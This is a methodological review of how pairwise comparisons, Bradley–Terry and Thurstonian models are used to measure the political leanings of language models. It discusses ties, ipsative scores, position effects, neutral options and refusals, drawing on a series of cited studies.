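Another approach is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on randomly redrawn data. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) used it to compare people's rankings of political proposals in Chile, France and Brazil with rankings from models that answered in the participants' place. It redrew the participants 2,000 times, refitting both rankings each time. The resulting intervals therefore reflect variation in who took part but not variation in the models' answers.

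The rank correlations between people and the three models ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 in France, 0.37 to 0.69 in Chile and 0.13 to 0.67 in Brazil. In Brazil, the model with the lowest correlation ordered only 54% of pairs as people did, when chance alone would give about 50%. Even the high correlations describe groups, so a model can reproduce the overall popularity of proposals in France without predicting what any particular person would choose.

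Researchers can also test whether a single set of scores describes a model's choices. They fit the scores to some of the choices and count how many of the rest the scores predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) did this for 28 combinations of model and subject area, and accuracy exceeded 85% in every case. High accuracy shows that a model ranks the options consistently, but not that it ranks them from left to right. A model that ranked policies by cost would pass the same test.

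### Cost and the choice of pairs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* items, so 150 policies make 11,175 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders takes 22,350 prompts. Mazeika and colleagues usually run each prompt ten times, so a full set of comparisons would take 223,500 answers from each model. Rating each of the 150 policies ten times would take 1,500.

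Most of those comparisons would add little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison adds *p*(1 − *p*) of information about the gap between two items, where *p* is the probability that the first one wins. This is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair, about 0.10 for a pair with an 88% favourite, and less than 0.01 for a pair 5 points apart, because the result is almost certain in advance.

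Mazeika and colleagues therefore choose pairs as they go. They start with a random set in which every item appears equally often, and fit initial scores. They then look for new pairs whose items have similar scores and have appeared in few comparisons. They ask the model about a batch of these pairs, refit the scores and repeat. With the same number of questions, this predicted choices more accurately than picking pairs at random.

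Political scientists have used the same idea with people. In *Measuring legislators’ ideological position in large chambers using pairwise-comparisons*, Breunig and Guinaudeau wanted to place all 709 members of the German Bundestag on a left-right scale, which allows 250,986 possible pairs. They paid 24 leaders of party youth organisations €75 each, €1,800 in total, to complete 500 comparisons apiece. If a respondent had placed A to the left of B and B to the left of C, the software skipped A against C and chose a pair whose order didn't follow from earlier answers. The survey produced 11,453 comparisons, fewer than one for every twenty possible pairs.

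The software's shortcut relies on respondents being consistent, but the scoring doesn't. If a respondent mistakenly put a far-right member to the left of a Green, some later questions would compare unhelpful pairs, but the answers to them would still be valid. The scores barely changed when Breunig and Guinaudeau removed any one respondent, and they matched known divisions within parties, such as the one between the Greens' "realist" and "fundamentalist" wings.

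Haak and Schaer tested ways to rank texts with fewer comparisons, using a simulation of 1,000 texts whose true scores they knew. Pairing texts with similar scores always worked better than pairing them randomly, and the Bradley–Terry model always worked better than Elo, the chess rating system. Elo updates scores after every match, so its results depend on the order of the matches.

Ranking texts in lists of ten was the most efficient of the good methods, because each list implies the results of 45 pairs. Three rounds of lists reached a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order and took the equivalent of 1,500 comparisons. Ordinary pairs took 12,000 comparisons over 24 rounds to reach 0.92. These results come from a simulated judge, so they can't show whether a real model ranks ten texts as accurately as it compares two, and ChatGPT's incomplete lists of senators are a reason to doubt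 it.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for an answer such as "both are equally conservative". The simplest remedy, which Wu and colleagues and the agencies study both use, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed giving ties a probability of their own. As set out in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), his model assigns a weight to each result:

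*i* wins: exp(λᵢ)

*j* wins: exp(λⱼ)

tie: ν × exp((λᵢ + λⱼ)/2)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. ν measures how readily the judge declares a tie, and when it is zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If ν is 1 and two policies have equal scores, a win, a loss and a tie each have a probability of one third. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring policy wins about 51% of comparisons, loses 19% and ties 31%.

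The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a chatbot compares two tax policies 100 times, prefers the first 10 times and the second 5 times, and calls the other 85 a tie. For a single pair, Davidson's model bases the gap only on the 10 wins and 5 losses, which gives ln(10/5), or 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each policy changes the tally to 52.5 against 47.5 and the gap to 0.10. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) discusses the statistician H. A. David's objection to this feature of Davidson's model, and argues that draws between two players are relevant to how far apart they are. The objection seems stronger still in politics, where 85 ties suggest that the chatbot has little preference between the policies.

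How ties are handled often matters less in practice. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which counting a tie as half a win for each side gave nearly the same scores as modeling ties. Breunig and Guinaudeau's respondents judged about 17% of pairs to be similar, and a Bradley–Terry model gave results much like those of their Davidson model, though less precise. Judges can also differ in how often they declare ties, so *EigenBench* (2025), which uses language models to judge one another's values, gives each judge its own tie parameter.

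### Placing senators and federal agencies

Early political applications tested what models had learned about other actors. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, compare the 102 people who served in the US Senate between 2019 and 2021 on general ideology, support for gun control and support for abortion rights. Each of the three resulting scales took 5,151 match-ups, each run three times.

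ChatGPT usually replied with a paragraph, so Wu and colleagues used a second prompt to extract the winner's name. When they asked which of two conservative Republicans was more liberal, ChatGPT often replied that neither was, so they asked which was more conservative instead. For pairs from different parties, the two wordings gave almost identical scores.

The results were repeatable, with any two runs correlating at 0.993 or higher on all three scales. Wu and colleagues also compared the ideology scores with DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure of how members of Congress vote. The correlation was 0.967 overall, but 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. The overall figure is higher because a scale that only separated the two parties would already correlate strongly with DW-NOMINATE. Chuck Grassley, for example, was the 48th most conservative senator by votes but the 8th according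 to ChatGPT.

Some of these differences may be improvements. DW-NOMINATE puts Bernie Sanders nearer the centre of his party because he sometimes votes against it from the left. ChatGPT's comparisons ranked him and Elizabeth Warren as the most liberal senators, and so did comparisons by 1,110 political activists. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the activists' scores at 0.941 and predicted them better than DW-NOMINATE did. They also correlated at 0.933 with scores based on campaign donations.

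ChatGPT could have learned some of these scores from its training data, which included the existing measures. The gun control scale was a better test. It put Sanders in the middle of the Democrats, which fits his caution on an issue that matters to hunters in Vermont. Among Republicans, the scale explained about 21% of the variation in the National Rifle Association's grades, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none. It also helped predict which Republicans would vote for a gun safety law in June 2022, nine months after ChatGPT's training data ended. That result comes from only 45 senators, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

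The agencies study applied the method to 123 US federal agencies, which form 7,503 pairs, using three open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4. Llama's scores correlated at 0.90 with the results of a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives, Mistral's at 0.80 and Phi-4's at 0.82. In Llama's ranking, the Environmental Protection Agency was the most liberal agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement the most conservative.

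The study also compared the scores with the mass layoffs that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began in 2025. Agencies that the models ranked as more liberal were more likely to have layoffs, even after allowing for budget and staff numbers. All three models came out before the layoffs started, so knowledge of the layoffs could not have influenced the scores. According to the study, models may misplace agencies that rarely appear in their training data. A Bradley–Terry model would hide this, because it gives such an agency a score even if every comparison was a guess.

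### Placing models beside politicians

Mazeika and colleagues used comparisons to measure models' own expressed positions. They wrote 150 proposals for US policy on healthcare, education, immigration and other issues. One was to abolish the federal death penalty and encourage states to do the same. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which "state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They averaged the answers over both orders of the outcomes and fitted a Thurstonian model to estimate each language model's utility for each proposal.

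Such a list shows which policies a model prefers, but it doesn't place the model on a political scale. Mazeika and colleagues added more than 30 politicians and party averages as reference points. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' answers after an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden."

The researchers then had to reduce 150 numbers per politician or model to two that they could plot. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the lists differ most. It gives each policy *k* a weight *w*ₖ and calculates a coordinate from the utilities *u*ₖ:

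coordinate = Σ *w*ₖ(*u*ₖ − average *u*ₖ)

Suppose there were only two policies, with weights of −0.7 for gun control and +0.7 for tax cuts. Someone whose utility was one point above average for gun control and one point below average for tax cuts would score −0.7 − 0.7 = −1.4. Someone with the opposite preferences would score +1.4. A second component captures as much of the remaining differences as possible.

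The calculation uses no information about left and right. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the first component as a left–right axis because the simulated Democrats ended up at one end and the simulated Republicans at the other. Most of the language models, all from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, formed a tight cluster. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

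The simulated politicians are the weakest part of the method. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so its portrayals of politicians may be out of date. They may also exaggerate party differences or reflect Llama's own political bias. A model that appears close to Biden on the plot makes choices similar to those Llama makes when told to be Biden. Aldahoul and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models with real legislators and voters.

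In May 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* reused the method on newer models. It used 136 policies in 18 categories, which form 9,180 pairs, and asked more directly which policy the model would prefer the US government to implement. It set the axes using only the utilities of 38 politicians and party platforms from the 2025 study, then placed the language models on the resulting map. Adding a new language model therefore doesn't move the others. In the 2025 study, the language models had helped determine the axes.

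The first component captured 76.6% of the variation among the 38 reference entities. Zero on this axis represents their average, not political neutrality.

| Politician (simulated) or language model | Position on the first axis |
|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | −11.6 |
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
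| Tulsi Gabbard | −1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |
| Donald Trump | +9.7 |
| Ted Cruz | +10.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored near the simulated Democrats, while Grok 4.3 was slightly on the Republican side of the average. The simulated Romney and Trump scored almost the same, though Romney was one of Trump's best-known Republican critics. Their policy preferences may be that similar, or Llama may have played both as a standard Republican. Either way, the axis separates the parties better than it shows differences within them.

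The study trained Qwen3-14B to handle matched left- and right-wing topics the same way, for example when asked to criticise Islam and Christianity. The training was not meant to change the model's policy preferences, but it moved the model about three points towards the middle. The study interprets this as a shift to more centrist preferences. Less consistent choices could also move the model towards the middle, just as random answers average out near the centre of the Political Compass. Comparing how well the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

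Refusals complicate the results for two other models. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes declined to choose, and the study counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which treats refusal as indifference and pulls the policies' utilities together. Some of Claude's apparent moderation could therefore come from refusals, depending on how often it refused and on which pairs.

The study excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused to answer so often. The selection procedure came to focus on pairs with the closest utilities, which reduces the number of questions needed when a model answers them. Gemini almost always refused to answer on those pairs.

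## Can a ranking show how far left or right a model is?

Suppose two language models rate three left-wing proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), where 3 is neutral:

| Proposal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance for everyone | 5 | 3 |
| Citizenship for long-settled undocumented immigrants | 4 | 2 |
| Moving money from the police to social services | 3 | 1 |

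Model A opposes none of the proposals, and Model B supports none. If a researcher asks for comparisons instead, both models will choose health insurance over citizenship and citizenship over the police cuts, so their rankings will be identical however many comparisons of these three proposals the researcher collects.

*Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (Bockenholt, 2004) describes this missing zero point as a problem common to all comparative methods. Ratings at least measure directly whether a model supports a proposal, although acquiescence can shift them away from the true level.

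### Mixing left-wing and right-wing proposals

Adding right-wing proposals to the list can show which way a model leans. Say the new items are lower health subsidies, tighter immigration limits and longer prison sentences. If Model A rates them 2, 1 and 1 and Model B rates them 5, 4 and 4, Model A will rank every left-wing proposal above every right-wing one, and Model B will do the opposite. But if Model B rated all three at 1, no right-wing proposal would rank above a left-wing one. The ranking would correctly show that Model B leans left, but not that it supports none of the proposals.

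The size of the measured lean depends on which proposals the researcher picks. Suppose a model chooses a left-wing crime policy over slightly longer sentences for burglars 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the researcher replaces the longer sentences with life sentences, the model might choose the left-wing policy 95% of the time, which is a gap of 2.9, even though its views haven't changed.

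Even the direction is reliable only if the left-wing and right-wing options are about equally extreme. Many conservatives would choose a small rise in the minimum wage over abolishing income tax, so a list full of such pairs would make them look left-wing.

### What a large gap means

A large gap between two fitted scores shows that a model consistently chose one option over the other, but it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. If an option wins 99% of the time, its score is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, higher than its rival's, even if the model only slightly prefers it.

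*Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation* (2019) applies Thurstone's model to video quality. In this model, the win rate depends only on μ/σ, where μ is the average difference in value between two options and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. A win rate of 99% means μ is 2.33 times σ. The average difference could be 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.43, or 40 points with a standard deviation of 17.2.

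With language models, part of this noise comes from the sampling temperature, a software setting. If a model answers with a single token, "A" or "B", halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of the more likely answer. An option that wins 73% of the time at temperature 1 wins about 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25, so the fitted gap grows from 1 to 2 to 4. A model can therefore appear more extreme than another with the same views because it answers more consistently.

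In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a DeepSeek model's favourite policy was a $2 trillion Green New Deal, which scored +2.02, followed by ending mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences, at +1.77. These scores are relative to the other policies on the list, so they don't show how strongly the model supports either one. The study also compared the quality of work that models produced for outcomes they ranked high and low, both political and non-political. The fitted scores of the high- and low-ranked outcomes were 2.18 apart on average, but the main result showed no detectable difference in quality.

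### Ipsative scores

A related problem arises when researchers use comparisons to score each model separately on each issue. Suppose a model ranks the three proposals above, and the researcher gives its first choice 2 points, its second 1 and its last 0. Model C supports all three equally, so its choices are random and each proposal averages about 1 point.

| Model | Ratings: health, immigration, policing | Points: health, immigration, policing |
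|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| B | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1 |

Model B scores higher than Model C on healthcare, although Model B is neutral on public insurance and Model C strongly supports it. Each model's points add up to 3, so a high score on one issue forces lower scores elsewhere. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, because they measure an issue or trait only relative to others within the same respondent. Ipsative scores can show that Model B is more liberal on healthcare than on policing, but not that it is more liberal than Model C on healthcare.

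Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, recount an example in which scientists as a group might score low on an aesthetic scale simply because they score very high on a theoretical one, even if they care about beauty as much as other people do.

Ipsative scores also distort correlations. If *k* scales have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(*k* − 1), whatever the respondents believe, which is −0.5 for three issues. Even if the models that were most liberal on healthcare were also the most liberal on immigration and policing, their scores on the three issues would correlate negatively on average. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the models have no ideology, in the sense that their views on one issue don't predict their views on another. With 30 scales the forced correlation shrinks to about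 −0.03, but few political questionnaires cover 30 issues.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same property when researchers make each model's scores add up to zero. It is then risky to compare two models' scores for a single policy, but comparing the scores of left-wing and right-wing policies on the same list can still be informative.

### Fixing the zero point

One remedy is to add "make no change to current law" to the list. Model A would rank this option level with the police cuts, at the bottom, while Model B would rank it level with health insurance, at the top. The researcher can then set this option's score to zero, so that positive scores show support for change and negative ones show opposition. Voters in real referendums often make the same kind of choice, between a proposal and the existing law.

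The status quo isn't politically neutral, however. Public health insurance for everyone would be a large change in the United States and almost none in Canada. A model may also rely on outdated law from its training data, so the prompt should describe the existing policy.

Thurstone also looked for a natural zero, and reported an experiment that located one on a scale of utility and showed that subjective values were additive. Additivity can fix a zero because a package of two things a person likes should beat either one alone, while a package of two things the person dislikes should lose to both. Suppose comparisons give one policy a score of 3, another 4, and a package of both 5, and the true zero is at *z*. If values add up, then

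(3 − *z*) + (4 − *z*) = 5 − *z*

so *z* is 2, and the true values are 1, 2 and 3. Policies don't always add up in this way. Someone might like a tax cut and a spending increase separately but reject the package because of the deficit.

Researchers can also anchor the scale to people. For each issue, Aldahoul and colleagues set the average strong Democrat to 0 and the average strong Republican to 1:

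position = (*x* − *D*) / (*R* − *D*)

Here *x* is the model's position before rescaling, and *D* and *R* are the averages for the two groups. A model at −0.2 is left of the average strong Democrat by a fifth of the distance between the groups. This scale has both a zero and a unit, but the unit is the distance between the groups, which varies by issue. When the groups are close together, a small difference in opinion produces a large difference in score.

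These positions come from questions about supporting or opposing individual policies, which can reveal an overall shift left or right that a ranking based on comparisons between policies might miss. In an exploratory analysis of three model families, each instruction-tuned version gave a smaller share of conservative answers than its base version: 20% versus 46% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 20% versus 37% for Falcon 3, and 17% versus 26% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen's base version may have been answering almost at random, since random answers would be about 50% conservative.

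The simulated politicians in the pairwise studies also serve as reference points, but ranking to the left of a simulated Joe Biden doesn't show whether a model supports a given policy.

### Graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, the model rates how much it prefers one option over the other, for example on a scale from 1 ("left option much more") through 4 ("about the same") to 7 ("right option much more"). The rating distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one, even if the model makes the same choice every time.

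*Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024), a study of language models' personalities, used seven-point graded comparisons, based on research with people. That research found graded comparisons more reliable than ordinary forced choices and about as valid. They also fitted their statistical model better than ratings did, and agreed slightly more with other people's descriptions of the respondent.

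Graded comparisons still don't establish a zero point. Models A and B differ by two points on every proposal, but the gaps between proposals are the same for both models, so they would give the same graded answers. The numerical scale also brings back some problems of ratings, since one model may answer "much more" where another with the same preference answers "slightly more".

### Thurstonian item response theory

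Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that ipsative scores result from bad scoring, not from comparisons themselves. Their alternative, Thurstonian item response theory, treats a choice as evidence about the traits behind the two statements. It works as follows:

1. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, *t* = μ + λη + ε. μ is the statement's general appeal, η is the respondent's position on the trait it measures, and ε is random noise. The loading λ shows how strongly the trait affects the statement's appeal, and in which direction.
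2. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility.
3. If statement *i* measures trait 1 and statement *k* measures trait 2, the probability of choosing *i* is Φ((μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢη₁ − λₖη₂) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²)), where ψ² is the variance of each statement's noise.
4. Software estimates the statements' properties from many respondents' choices, then finds the trait scores that best explain each respondent's answers.

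Suppose trait 1 is economic leftness and trait 2 is social liberalism. Model A scores 2 and 1, Model B scores 0 and −1, all statements have the same general appeal, and the denominator is 1. If an economically left-wing statement is paired with a socially liberal one, and both have loadings of 1, the numerator is 2 − 1 = 1 for Model A and 0 − (−1) = 1 for Model B. Both models choose the economic statement 84% of the time, even though Model A scores two points higher on each trait.

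If the economic statement is paired with a socially conservative one, whose loading is −1, the numerator becomes 2 + 1 = 3 for Model A and 0 − 1 = −1 for Model B. Model A then chooses the economic statement 99.9% of the time and Model B only 16%. Pairs whose statements point in opposite directions therefore provide most of the information about level. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) shows that even a simple points system stops being fully ipsative when it includes such pairs.

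The problem is worse with a single left–right trait, because the choice between two equally left-wing statements doesn't depend on the respondent's politics. *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* (Jansen and Schulze, 2023) gives a formula in which the trait enters as (λᵢ − λₖ)η, where η is the respondent's position on the trait and λᵢ and λₖ are the statements' loadings. Two equally left-wing statements have the same loading, so this term is zero. Nearly equal loadings can also make the estimation fail, according to *A Lognormal Ipsative Model for Multidimensional Compositional Items*.

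Thurstonian scores still have no zero point that marks the political center. The Thurstonian model usually sets the average of each trait to zero, so a score of 0 means average among these respondents. If all the respondents are left-leaning chatbots, a chatbot that scores 0 also leans left.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares maintain that their scores avoid the problems of ipsative data. Schulte and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose true traits they knew. When the statements in each block pointed the same way, the scores were still partly ipsative, even with 30 traits. Under the best conditions, people's estimated averages across all traits correlated with their true averages at no more than 0.85. With realistic loadings, an average person's score on one trait had a 95% margin of error of at least 0.9 standard deviations either way, a range that covers 63% of the population.

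The method was also only modestly more reliable than counting points, by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one earlier study that Schulte and colleagues cite, Thurstonian scores did not predict job performance, while simple ipsative scores from the same questionnaire correlated with it at 0.38.

Adding opposite-direction pairs improves the measurement, but if one statement makes the respondent look good and the other makes them look bad, they may answer to make a good impression. Jansen and Schulze therefore call the common advice to mix directions counterproductive.

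### Matched pairs and social desirability

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether comparisons reduce it in nine models: three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. They measured the "Big Five" personality traits, which are agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness.

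The researchers began with 100 personality statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each was, from 1 to 9. As a check, the two models also rated 100 adjectives, and their ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. An optimisation program then selected 60 of the statements and arranged them in 30 pairs, with a different trait for each statement in a pair. The desirability scores within a pair differed by 0.03 points on average and never by more than 0.18. For example, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" both scored 9.

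Okada and colleagues had each model play 50 invented people with known personality profiles. Each persona rated 60 statements from 1 to 7 and also judged the same statements in 30 graded comparisons. It did both twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. They scored both formats with item response theory, using a Thurstonian model for the comparisons, then divided the average shift in scores between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the shifts.

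Testing nine models on five traits gave 45 shifts for each format. With ratings, all 45 were statistically significant, in the desirable direction, and similar in size to the shifts in people told to fake. With matched comparisons, only four were significant, though some models still shifted by more than a negligible amount.

However, the comparisons often recovered the assigned personalities less accurately than the ratings did. Most models' comparison scores still correlated with the assigned profiles at 0.5 or above. Okada and colleagues caution that the comparisons may have been at a disadvantage, because both formats used the same number of statements but the comparisons produced only 30 answers per questionnaire, while the ratings produced 60. They recommend ratings for recovering a persona under honest conditions, and matched comparisons when some answers would make a model look better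 than others, including in surveys of values.

The drop from 45 shifts to four may overstate how well comparisons resist faking. If neuroticism is treated as emotional stability, the two statements in each of the 30 pairs either both describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end. A model that makes itself look better on all five traits therefore changes its response to both statements in each pair, and much of the change cancels out. These comparisons would also partly hide a real improvement on all five traits. The same design in politics could hide a real move to the left on every issue.

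In an earlier test, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about their own nature as AI systems. In the forced-choice test, the models ranked groups of three statements whose desirability scores were within two points of each other on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues gave each statement 1, 0 or −1 points by its rank, reversed the sign for negative statements, and did not use item response theory. If all three statements in a group are positive, the points always add up to zero, so the scores are still partly ipsative.

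Consistency ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and from 0.33 to 0.85 for ratings, but the two indexes measure different things. The forced-choice index is how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when their positions in the prompt change. Random rankings would score about 0.66. The rating index compares a model's average rating of positive statements with its average reverse-scored rating of negative ones. Random ratings would score close to 1, because both averages would be near the middle of the scale. A model that strongly agreed with everything would score 0.14. The low rating scores are therefore evidence of response bias, not of ratings that change from run to run.

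Li and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature than ratings are. They varied temperature only in the forced-choice test, so their experiment can't show that ratings would have changed more.

The format made less difference in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), a newer study of how personas manage their emotions. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, either choosing one of three strategies or rating each from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats. For example, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express their feelings genuinely. So the format can matter little for such patterns, though this study did not instruct the model to make a good impression.

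### What political pairs would need

A political version of Okada and colleagues' test would need to match statements on more than desirability. The proposals in each pair should also be similarly extreme, specific and costly, and should depart from current law to a similar degree. Otherwise, a model might choose the cheaper or vaguer one for reasons unrelated to left and right.

Desirability is harder to match in politics because it depends on the audience. Okada and colleagues warn that it varies with culture and context, and recommend collecting new ratings for each setting. They also dropped two statements about voting from their questionnaire, partly because ideology affects the answers. But they kept "Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists", which scored 4.90 for desirability, and paired it with "Don't talk a lot", which scored 4.98. A score near the middle could mean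 that most people are indifferent to the statement, or that half admire it and half dislike it.

Suppose Democrats rate a statement supporting gun control 9 out of 9 for desirability and Republicans rate it 1, while a statement supporting gun rights gets the opposite ratings. Both statements average 5, so a matching program would treat them as a perfect pair. But a model that adapts to its user would clearly favor the gun control statement with a Democrat and the gun rights statement with a Republican.

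Matching the statements separately for each party would remove that cue, but it would tend to produce pairs of equally left-wing or equally right-wing statements, which reveal the least about a model's position on a left–right scale. A researcher could instead keep pairing left-wing statements with right-wing ones and repeat the comparisons while instructing the model to impress a progressive audience, a conservative audience, or no one in particular. Comparing the scores would show how much the audience could change them.

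## Do forced choices reveal one consistent set of political preferences?

Building a political ranking from forced choices requires assuming that the model has preferences before the prompt makes it pick an option, and that those preferences fit into a single order. Some critics argue that forcing a choice creates a preference, and others argue that the choices don't fit one ranking.

### Position effects

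Pairwise studies usually list each option first in half of the prompts, so a chatbot that always answers "A" looks indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models give the same letter in both orders to express indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It took the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. On pairs where the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

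These results don't show that the model is exactly indifferent. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car to $3,000 but have a stronger bias towards answering "A". Averaging would improve the predictions in that case too, because it cancels that bias.

Averaging win rates across the two orders can also make a real preference look weaker. Suppose a model prefers a carbon tax to a subsidy for home insulation by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and listing an option first adds 2 points. The tax then wins 95% of the time when listed first (1 + 2 = 3 points ahead) and 27% when listed second (1 − 2 = −1). The average is 61%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the correct gap. But this doesn't work if the model answers "A" every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. In that case, the researcher learns only that any preference is too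 weak to overcome the position effect.

### Allowing neutral answers

Researchers can also give the model the option of expressing no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. They first asked which of two values the model would prioritise in the abstract. They then presented 3,000 concrete dilemmas between the same values, and ranked the values by how often the model's decisions favoured them. They asked both kinds of question as forced choices, and again with "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers.

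When the models could answer neutrally, 48.2% to 100% of their abstract answers were neutral, depending on the model. The effect on the match between the two rankings depended on where the researchers allowed neutral answers:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
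| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. When they allowed neutral answers in the abstract questions only, the abstract ranking used just the pairs on which a model took a side, and it matched the model's decisions in the dilemmas better than when they forced a choice on every pair. This supports the objection to forced choices, since the forced answers on the remaining pairs seem to have added mostly noise.

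The sharp drop in correlation in the last row is harder to interpret. Some models answered almost every dilemma neutrally, which left too few decisions for a reliable ranking, even if the models have firm preferences. The remaining decisions may also come from unusual dilemmas in which one action was clearly worse. The low correlation therefore reflects a lack of usable answers and doesn't show that the models had no preferences.

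Offering a neutral answer can also erase a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently by country, and would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when the scale included a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score. This test covered only one model and one sensitive subject.

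Khan and colleagues also tested whether comparisons and separate ratings give the same result when both allow a middle answer. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge 600 pairs of job application letters in which the two letters expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models rated each letter separately, the differences between the two ratings clustered around zero, but their preferences were more spread out and sometimes extreme when they compared the letters directly.

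The average preference differed significantly between the two formats on three of the six cultural dimensions. But asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering had a larger effect than the format on five of the six. A study that compares ratings with pairwise choices should therefore use the same reasoning instructions for both.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applies the objection to politics. It reports that an instruction-tuned model gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts in the study, whereas studies using the Political Compass Test and similar questionnaires had found a left-leaning bias. The measured lean may therefore come from default answers that happen to match what the questionnaires count as progressive.

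This is a good reason not to assume that a model will volunteer left-wing views in ordinary conversation, but a weaker reason to dismiss the lean as an accident of the format. Reversing the order of the options cancels out a habit of answering "A", so a model that consistently chooses the left-wing policy in both orders is responding to the policies' content. It is expressing a position under forced choice, even if it would write a balanced essay on the same subject.

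### Weak preferences and refusals

Defenders of forced choice reply that it can reveal preferences a model would otherwise decline to state. Mazeika and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, while its choices show a clear ranking. "All lives are equal" also makes the best impression, so GPT-4o's unanimous "no preference" could reflect social desirability as easily as indifference.

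*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) provides some evidence for this reply. It tested models on comparisons designed to detect social bias, with and without the option "prefer not to answer". Models used the option, but the preferences among answers that still took a side rarely shifted by more than five percentage points. How often a model declined to answer was also a poor predictor of bias in its other answers.

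The difference from GPT-4o's answers about countries may come from the subject, the models or the wording of the option. A model that picks "no preference" asserts that the two options are equal, while one that picks "prefer not to answer" leaves its preference unstated. Wachter and colleagues cite research on people in which a middle category improved validity on topics where many respondents were truly neutral, but reduced it on polarising topics. If models behave similarly, a middle category would be least useful on topics like abortion or immigration, where researchers most want to measure a lean.

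Refusals don't reliably indicate neutrality either. When Barmettler asked models to vote on Swiss referendum proposals, Gemini refused 98% of the time with a brief German prompt but only 13% with full context. The models voted yes or no on single proposals rather than comparing them, but the results show that a model can refuse because of how a question is presented rather than because it lacks an answer.

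Detecting a weak preference takes many answers. If a model chooses the carbon tax in 55% of 100 independent answers, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a model with no preference could easily produce the same result. Distinguishing 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 answers, which should come from varied prompts.

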